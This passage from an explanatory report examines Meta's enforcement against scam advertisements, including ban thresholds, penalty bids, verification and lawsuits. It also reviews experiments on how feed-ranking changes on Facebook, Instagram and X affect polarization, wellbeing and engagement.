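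Meta also said it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 by early November. A year later it put the figure for the past year at more than 159 million, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). The number of removals could rise because Meta is catching a larger share of scams or fraudsters are submitting more. The number also can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, since one advertisement can appear millions of times before Meta removes it and another may never appear at all.

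### Are other platforms better?

No platform publishes how common scams are among its ads, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* noted in November 2025. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024. Platformer treats this as a sign that Meta does less than its rivals, but the comparison is weak because Google sells more advertising and may receive more scams.

A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. In February 2024, police in Singapore reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. Meta's apps are very popular, so some of this difference would exist even if every platform were equally safe. The figures probably also include many scams that didn't start with an advertisement.

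Meta staff who studied online communities of fraudsters in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business, found that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. Propellerfish described TikTok as "stricter" and reported that Google required thorough identity checks.

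Outside researchers who measure scams with Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, may undercount them. After regulators in Japan began searching it for scams, Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

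Stone says this isn't misleading, because Meta removes the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals help users, but they make the library a poor guide to how many scams remain, since staff have cleaned up the searches that regulators are likely to try. A better audit would use search terms that Meta couldn't predict, or record the advertisements that a random sample of people see.

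### When Meta bans an advertiser

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. If the software accurately estimates a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, about 90 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep advertising.

Some caution is sensible, because a small business banned by mistake may lose most of its customers. But requiring 95% certainty of fraud before a ban implies that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting about 19 fraudsters stay. That seems hard to justify when the fraudsters may be taking people's savings.

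Other rules were lenient too. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500. In early 2025, managers told the team that vets suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

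Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more, because the level of fraud there seems to have depended heavily on how hard it tried. In 2024 its staff calculated that 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers, over $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some other measures, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

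### Charging suspected fraudsters more

In 2024 Meta began charging likely fraudsters more to win auctions if they fell below the 95% threshold. Its staff call this a "penalty bid". One target was Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers although more than half of its advertisements broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta only later cut ties with the company.

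Reuters doesn't give Meta's formula, but a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up, illustrates how such a penalty could work. Suppose each showing is worth $0.20 to an honest advertiser and $0.30 to a suspect one, and each bids that amount. The platform divides the suspect advertiser's bid by a penalty before comparing the two bids.

| Suspect's bid divided by | Adjusted bid | Winner | Price paid |
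|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | $0.30 | Suspect | $0.20 |
| 1.4 | $0.21 | Suspect | $0.28 |
| 2 | $0.15 | Honest advertiser | $0.15 |

When the platform divides the suspect's bid by 1.4, the suspect has to bid $0.28 to match the honest advertiser, because 0.28 / 1.4 = 0.20. The suspect's profit per showing falls from $0.10 to $0.02, but the viewer still sees the scam and the platform earns 40% more. Dividing by 2 reduces the suspect's bid to $0.15, so the honest advertiser wins and the viewer doesn't see the scam. But the honest advertiser only has to beat $0.15, so the platform earns a quarter less than it would without a penalty.

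The scam ad loses the auction once the penalty divisor exceeds 1.5. A platform that cared only about its revenue from this auction would set the divisor just below 1.5, where the scam still wins and the platform earns almost $0.30.

The result is different when some suspects value a showing more than others do. For example, 100 auctions might have a divisor of 1.4 and an honest bid of $0.20 each. If the suspect's advertisement is worth $0.25 in 80 of them and $0.30 in the other 20, the penalty removes 80 scams and total revenue falls from $20.00 to $19.89. If the split is 50–50, the penalty removes 50 scams and revenue rises to $22.93. So a penalty can deter many fraudsters whether it raises or lowers the platform's revenue.

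Meta's reported results look more like the first case. Stone said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which is evidence against the penalty being mainly a way to make money. But Tony LoPresti, Santa Clara's county counsel, says that Meta has "established a system for monetizing and profiting from fraud", according to the Miami Herald. Both could be right, because Meta can earn less overall while earning more from each remaining scam.

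A more serious problem is that a uniform penalty protects the most vulnerable people last, because the fake investment scheme's effective bid is highest for the people most likely to respond. With a divisor of 1.4, the bid for someone with a 0.008 probability of leaving a phone number would fall from $0.24 to $0.17, and that person would stop seeing the ad. Someone with a 0.01 probability would still see it. A fall in the total number of scams could hide this. Meta could avoid the problem by increasing the penalty for viewers with a high predicted probability of responding, or by banning advertisers at a lower level of certainty.

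### Checking who advertisers are

A banned fraudster can often come back under another name. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a person could buy most advertisements on Meta with only a user account, which they could open with a name, a birthdate and either an email address or a phone number. Regulators have therefore pushed for universal advertiser verification, which requires every advertiser to pass an identity check.

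Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. According to Meta's documents, 55% of its advertising revenue came from verified sources in 2024. Stone put the figure at 70% in late 2025 and said in October 2026 that Meta had expanded verification further. These percentages aren't comparable, because Google's figure is a share of advertisers, while Meta's are shares of revenue. A few large, verified brands could account for much of Meta's revenue while many small advertisers remained unverified.

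Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. They thought they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Meta considered announcing universal verification in 2025 but dropped the plan. According to the documents, it chose to accept verification only where lawmakers required it, although Stone disputes that Meta has tried to stall regulation.

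#### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan made verification compulsory after a rise in investment scams. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed its total profits in Taiwan.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls over the past year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. Its figures cover only those two types of scam and a longer period. They also reflect other measures, including Taiwan's own software for scanning advertisements and a website where people can report fraud, so verification alone doesn't explain the falls.

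Some of the fraud moved to other countries. Many advertisers choose several countries at once, and when Meta couldn't show their advertisements in Taiwan, its software spent more of their budgets in the others. This recovered much of Meta's lost revenue, but staff noted that the harm moved too. Strict rules in one country can therefore expose people in other countries to more fraud. Meta could prevent much of this by pausing an advertiser everywhere as soon as it fails an identity check in one country.

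Verification also has limits. Propellerfish found that Chinese advertisers could easily buy accounts and that fraudsters used AI to forge documents. Stone says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that other tools have more effect. Still, Meta found in one analysis in Taiwan that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. Some of that difference must be because honest businesses are more willing to identify themselves, but a check that deters fraudsters is useful.

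### Lawsuits and who pays the victims

The Reuters reports led to lawsuits against Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025 (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America then sued in Washington, D.C. (FOX 13 Seattle, *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*, 2026). Santa Clara County sued in May 2026 on behalf of all Californians.

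On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements. The state wants penalties for each violation, repayment to consumers, and a court order requiring Meta to address the scams. Meta called the case "unfounded" and said it would fight it.

US law gives platforms broad protection from lawsuits over what other people publish, which is probably why Rhode Island stresses Meta's own part in the advertisements. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, lists design assistance, targeting and optimization among the services Meta provided, and alleges that Meta "helped create, refine, and distribute" fraudulent advertisements. Examples like the AI-written variants that Meta offered Horwitz could support this allegation. The state also accuses Meta of deceiving the public about its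 efforts to stop scams, a claim that concerns Meta's own statements.

People who sue as individuals have had less success. In June 2026 a federal judge threw out a case about fraudsters' property advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another judge dismissed a proposed class action that blamed Meta's AI tools for enabling investment scams. The judge found that federal securities law barred the state-law claims.

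In another case, now before a federal appeals court, Facebook users suing Meta argue that it can keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta replies that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta surely can't stop every scam, but that doesn't settle whether it should keep the money from advertisers it already suspects of fraud.

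Regulators outside the United States have pressed Meta too. Taiwan fined the company about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. The European Commission formally asked Meta how it manages the risks of scam advertisements. Singapore demanded an explanation and said it would extend its verification rules.

#### Fines compared with repayment

Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. According to one document, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

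That forecast may be too low. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it designed its platforms to addict children, and in October a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a case about misleading consumers over privacy. Neither case concerned scams, but both involved far more than $1 billion.

Making platforms repay victims would change the calculation more directly. One internal analysis estimated that such rules could cost up to $9.3 billion in Europe and Britain. At $1.28 per 1,000 showings, Meta would earn about $5,000 from showing higher-risk scams 3.9 million times. If even one viewer lost $5,000, repaying them would wipe out that revenue. A platform that had to repay victims would lose money on many advertisers it only suspected of fraud, so it would have good reason to ban them well before it was 95% certain.

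Full liability could also make platforms turn away honest businesses that are new or hard to check. A narrower rule could require a platform to repay losses only when it had already flagged the advertiser as a likely fraudster or ignored a valid report. The platform might then flag fewer advertisers to avoid liability, so regulators would need to inspect how it decides which ones to flag.

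## What happens to people when the feed is changed

It is usually harder to tell whether a hostile feed has changed someone's opinions than how much money they lost to a scam advertisement, because opinions change for many other reasons. Researchers therefore change the feeds of randomly chosen people and compare their later survey answers with those of people whose feeds were not changed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

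Academics and Meta researchers ran a series of experiments together around the 2020 US presidential election and published the first results in July 2023. The best-known experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

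The table shows roughly how the Facebook feeds differed. It applies the relative changes in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) to the average feed.

| Posts in every 100 | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Uncivil | 3.2 | 1.8 |

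The chronological feed was more political and less reliable, but more polite. People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American who used the platform monthly, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) wrongly gives the drop as 73%.

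After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on political issues, or political knowledge.

Other experiments in the series had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the political news people saw by more than half. They ended up knowing less about the news but were no less polarized. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

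*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people become extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Meta lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics for those in the treatment group. This group got 36.2% of its content from such sources, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, did not detectably change.

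The change to people's political reading was smaller than it sounds. If 13.5 posts in 100 are political and the cut applied equally to political and other posts, the treatment removed only two or three like-minded political posts from every 100 posts. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and little went to posts from the other side.

"No detectable effect" also does not rule out small effects. In the Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 SD or more. Stray and colleagues later tested five alternative ranking rules on three platforms and found a reduction in affective polarization of 0.03 SD. The two studies measured polarization somewhat differently, but an effect that small could easily have gone undetected in the Facebook experiment.

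### Meta's emergency changes

Meta altered the ranked feed while these experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter about the chronological-feed experiment, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them. The ranked feed was their control condition, so the changes altered the baseline for the comparison.

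Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March. The chronological feed contained 69% more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. If the emergency changes caused all of the 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, the difference between the feeds would have been about 28% without them (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28).

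That correction is probably too large, since the drop began nearly six weeks into a three-month experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Facebook's ordinary ranking probably also showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but by a smaller margin than the paper implies.

The consequences for the polarization result are less certain. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer, the study could have missed a harmful effect of the normal one. But the letter contains no evidence on attitudes, so it doesn't show that the normal feed had such an effect.

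Researchers have also argued about Meta's role. Nyhan and colleagues write that Meta couldn't block any results and that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, an outside academic who evaluated the project, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent", according to Iyer, but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

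The argument was still going in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) rejected a claim that such research had given companies control over how variables were coded. Their critics argued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate. They also said that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Meta could settle much of the factual dispute by publishing what each of the 63 changes did and when it took effect. Most of that is still unknown, according to Bagchi and colleagues.

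### Turning X's ranking on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and two colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of turning ranking on. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, the researchers paid American users to stick to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and assigned the feeds at random. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment turned ranking on for some users and off for others.

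The table shows averages for the 4,965 people who finished, except in the third row, which covers 4,700 of them, and the last row, which covers the 2,387 who shared their account names. Republican priorities are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations are the criminal ones into Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Stayed ranked | Turned ranking off |
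|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the ranking on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 percentage points, opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 and anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people, which made effects easier to detect.

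People's views on certain issues shifted, but neither change altered their affective polarization or party loyalty.

The people who turned the ranking on also ended up with views very close to those of people who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the ranked feed shifts people's views within weeks and the shift lasts. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

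#### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their chronological feed and in their ranked feed. The ranked feed had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed), liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%) and posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). It had a smaller share of posts by news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

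The ranked feed still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, and two or three extra conservative posts in 100 may not explain why people's views changed. The results by party are also puzzling. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views hardly changed. Among Republicans and independents, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they accounted for most of the shift in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more willing to accept a conservative message, but warn that the sample is too small to compare groups reliably. Losing more than half of the news posts may have mattered as much as gaining conservative ones, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

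The effect may run in a different direction elsewhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which happened to be more conservative when and where the study was done.

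#### How newly followed accounts could explain the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues think that turning the ranking off does little because people still follow the accounts it recommended earlier. In an invented example, someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day, then follows five activists they found through the ranked feed, who each post 20 times a day. If this person goes back to the chronological feed, 100 of its 300 daily posts will come from the activists, who are fewer than 5% of the accounts followed.

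The data fit this idea. People who turned the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept it off. People who turned the ranking off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

But only about four more people in every 100 followed any conservative account after turning the ranking on, and the published comparisons don't show whether these were the same people who changed their minds. Nobody in the experiment turned the ranking on for seven weeks and then off again, which would directly test whether the effect lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed tended to be slightly older and more educated, and to use X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they couldn't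 rule out differences in personality. Someone who deliberately avoids the ranked feed may react to it more strongly than someone who never thought about it.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that moved only one kind of post and left the rest of the ranked feed unchanged.

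X doesn't let outsiders alter its ranking, but a person can alter what their own browser displays. The researchers' browser extension worked in four steps:

1. X sends the person's browser a batch of ranked posts, and the extension intercepts it before anything appears on the screen.
2. The extension passes the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model picks out the political ones and checks each for eight features. These include hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties.
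3. The server counts a post as hostile if it has at least four of the eight, and moves it according to the person's group.
4. The browser shows the reordered feed, about three seconds late the first time.

Such experiments usually need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Two political scientists make this point in a commentary summarised in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). One of them, Joshua Tucker, co-led the academics on the Meta project. An extension also lets researchers observe their comparison group's feed. X may still change its ranking during the study, but the change reaches both groups, so researchers can still measure the effect of moving the posts.

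This extension worked only on desktop computers, and it could reorder only the posts X had already sent. To show people additional hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds for the first three. Of the 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who finished, 727 were in a test of reducing hostile posts and 529 in a test of increasing them, each with its own control group. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6% of the average feed.

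| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |

Both tests moved people's feelings by about two degrees on the 100-point thermometer, in the expected directions. Most participants (74%) didn't notice that the extension had affected their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

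The confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be anywhere from a small fraction of a degree to nearly five degrees. Oddly, a 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. That may be chance, given how wide the intervals are, or it may be because the added posts always matched the reader's own politics and so attacked the other side.

### Explaining the different results

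The length of the experiments can't explain why some found effects on polarization and others didn't. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after changing feeds for a week, while Guess and colleagues found none after three months.

The political direction of the effects may depend on the platform. X in 2023 had a new owner, many political users and a ranking that favored conservative posts, while politics was a small part of Facebook. But the experiments by Gauthier and Piccardi both took place on X, and only Piccardi's experiment changed how participants felt about the other party, so the platform can't fully explain the differences in results.

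Prior exposure is a good explanation for Gauthier's asymmetry, and it would also explain the null results at Meta, where participants had already used ranked feeds for years. But long exposure doesn't seem to make people's feelings permanent, since Piccardi's participants were also using X's ranked feed and their feelings still warmed when the hostile posts disappeared.

The results seem to differ mainly because the researchers changed different things. On Facebook, the chronological feed removed between one and two uncivil posts from every 100 and added about two political ones, so any benefits and harms may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten hostile political posts from every 100 and changed little else. The number of posts changed can't be the only factor, because the two teams used different definitions and the test that added posts had an effect after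 changing only two or three in 100. Still, targeting posts for their hostility appears to work better than reordering the whole feed.

Whether a study finds a political effect also depends on which attitudes it measures. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported none if they had asked only about party loyalty and feelings towards the parties. They argue that these attitudes are deeply rooted, whereas people were still making up their minds about events such as the Trump investigations. That is plausible, although Piccardi's results show that some changes to the feed can also shift feelings towards a party.

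The Meta experiments measured whether people moved apart on the issues, which is different from whether they moved in one direction. If Democrats and Republicans both become three points more conservative, the gap between them stays the same. This distinction may not explain much of the difference between the Meta and X results, since on X mainly one side moved, which would normally widen the gap.

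*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes two pairs of older experiments with conflicting results. In the first pair, people followed or subscribed to particular political accounts, and polarization rose in one experiment and fell in the other. In the second pair, people stopped using Facebook altogether. Polarization fell in one experiment, while hostility towards other groups rose in the other. In the largest experiment of this second kind, part of the Meta project, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Affective polarization fell slightly, but the change was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

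### Wellbeing

Changing the feed seems to affect people's mood while they read but not their overall satisfaction with life. In surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. Feelings of calm and excitement didn't change.

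These differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment. The emotions may have faded, or the survey may have been too crude to detect a difference of this size, since it asked people to rate from memory, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion.

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from turning X's ranking on or off. Stray and colleagues also found none when they tested alternative feeds for up to six months. They cite a study by Oldemburgo de Mello and others, who questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives and found lower wellbeing around the times they used Twitter. That study wasn't an experiment, so people may have turned to Twitter when they already felt bad.

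All three experiments tested different feeds, not life without social media, and their participants were adults, so they don't bear directly on the debate about teenagers. Experiments in which people quit social media can also mislead, because the short-term effects of stopping may not reveal the effects of long-term use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with smoking. Long-term smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a researcher who looked no further might conclude that cigarettes improve mood and keep weight down.

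### Why individual experiments can miss effects on a whole society

These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others keep theirs. Critics of social media mostly worry about what happens when everybody has a ranked feed, and those effects may be quite different.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to an electricity grid. Suppose engineers test whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and nothing happens. If they raise it at enough substations to bring the grid down, the power goes out everywhere, including at the substations they left alone. In both cases, the treated and untreated substations look the same, so the engineers could wrongly conclude that demand does not cause blackouts.

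Experiments that change only some users' feeds can miss part of ranking's effect because users influence one another. Randomized experiments normally rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. But someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that their friends found through ranked feeds and shared. Suppose ranking cools a person's feelings towards the other party by 2 degrees through their own feed, and by another 3 degrees through what their friends share and talk about. Changing only that person's feed would reveal just the 2-degree effect, while changing everyone's would eventually reveal all 5 degrees.

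Writers also respond to their whole audience. An angry columnist with a million followers would hardly notice if a platform gave 1,000 people a calmer feed, but would lose readers and might change their tone if everyone got one. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their ranking rules would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone.

They may be right, but the effect could also shrink. Columnists might learn to write divisive posts that the classifier doesn't recognise, as spammers do with spam filters. The argument about individual experiments shows that a small measured effect is compatible with a large effect on society, but it gives no reason to think that the large effect exists.

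Experiments that remove something can also miss its lasting effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of the language-learning app Duolingo. If long-time users stop for a week, they will still speak the language about as well as before, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's present state depends on its history, so removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. The results from X look like an example, and they suggest that more experiments should introduce ranking to people who haven't been using it, though such people are becoming hard to find.

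Economists can get closer to measuring effects on a whole society by comparing places that got internet access or social media at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, these studies fairly consistently find that social media increased hate crimes, lowered trust, or increased polarization and support for populists. Their estimates include the effects people have on one another, which experiments on individuals miss. But they depend on the assumption that the places would otherwise have developed alike, and they measure the arrival of the internet or a whole platform, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from ranking.

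Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recommend recruiting connected groups of people, so that friends get the same feed. A platform could go further and randomly assign whole cities to different ranking rules for a year. An experiment with 100 cities would have only 100 independent units to compare, even with millions of residents, so it could still miss small effects. It would also need the platform's cooperation, because a browser extension can't change the feeds of everyone in a city.

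## Other ranking rules, their costs and the law

Platforms could show people fewer hostile posts. Researchers can test how much use and advertising platforms would lose by doing so, and the most direct test so far hid such posts.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, describe an experiment from the summer of 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults on desktop computers, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants.

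The extension hid anything that Detoxify, the classifier used in the X audit, scored above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten human raters would call a text toxic. The content below moved up to fill the gap, usually within half a second. The recruitment material didn't mention toxicity, so people probably didn't join because of strong feelings about it.

About 7% of the content disappeared, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. The platforms kept offering both groups equally toxic content, so their software doesn't seem to have reacted.

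| Change per person | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of what people wrote | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

The number of advertisements served on Facebook fell much more than the time people spent there, apparently because people also scrolled through fewer posts. The researchers counted every advertisement a platform served, including the few that the extension hid, so hiding them didn't cause the fall.

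At the 2022 price of $6.72 per 1,000 showings, losing 2.3 advertisements costs Facebook about 1.5 cents per person per day, or about $560 million a year for 100 million similar users. This estimate is rough, because the participants were heavy desktop users and advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed. However, Twitter's history suggests that advertisers' objections may not last. Its average price per 1,000 showings fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover worried many advertisers, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

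The experiment had no group that lost the same number of harmless posts, so some of the decline could have come from people having less to read. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this took extra time and earned them nothing.

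Their curiosity didn't necessarily mean they enjoyed the posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than further posts like a similar neutral one. They didn't want more money to read posts like one that was full of swearing but not hateful, and they found that post more entertaining than a cleaner version. A platform that counts clicks would treat the hateful post and the one full of swearing as equally successful.

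#### Where the lost time went

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw less toxic content spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. They spent an estimated total of about 2.3 fewer minutes on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so much of that time may have gone to competitors. The finding remains in a version revised in May 2026.

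This gives each platform a reason to wait for the others to act first. A platform that reduces hostile content alone loses users to its rivals, while the benefits of politer users spread to every site those users visit. If all the large platforms had to make the same change, each would probably lose fewer users. Nobody has tested this, and some people might give up social media rather than switch platforms.

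A ranking change can also reduce harm mainly by driving people away. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in India in which people shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts and partly because they became choosier about what to share.

#### A possible cost to users

A newer experiment found that people felt worse when toxic content was hidden from them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 desktop users and hid toxic content from some of them on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

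This time the researchers included a group that had a matching share of posts removed at random, and its mental health didn't change. The harm was still there six weeks after the first follow-up survey, and it was similar during and outside an election campaign.

Loneliness may explain why mental health worsened. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and mental health worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people rather than organizations and large creators. Hiding a friend's angry post about the council also hides what the friend is upset about. There was almost no effect among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centers on topics rather than friendships.

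The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry while reading when hostile posts moved down their feeds, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from their alternative rules. Both studies mostly left people's posts available somewhere or replaced them, so the harm may come from hiding posts. The researchers suggest covering toxic posts with a label and letting people choose whether to open them. They also suggest moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

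### Five other things a feed could favour

Removing bad posts is only one option. A feed can also use the same prediction machinery to favour something other than engagement.

| What the feed favours | Input | Scoring rule | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say they want | Ratings of particular posts | Add a point for "more like this" and subtract one for "less" | Few people answer, and political feeds may tilt towards the reader's side |
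| Values people choose | A questionnaire or sliders, plus a model's labels for each post | Multiply each value in a post by the person's weight for it, then add up | The effect gets harder to recognise as people adjust more values |
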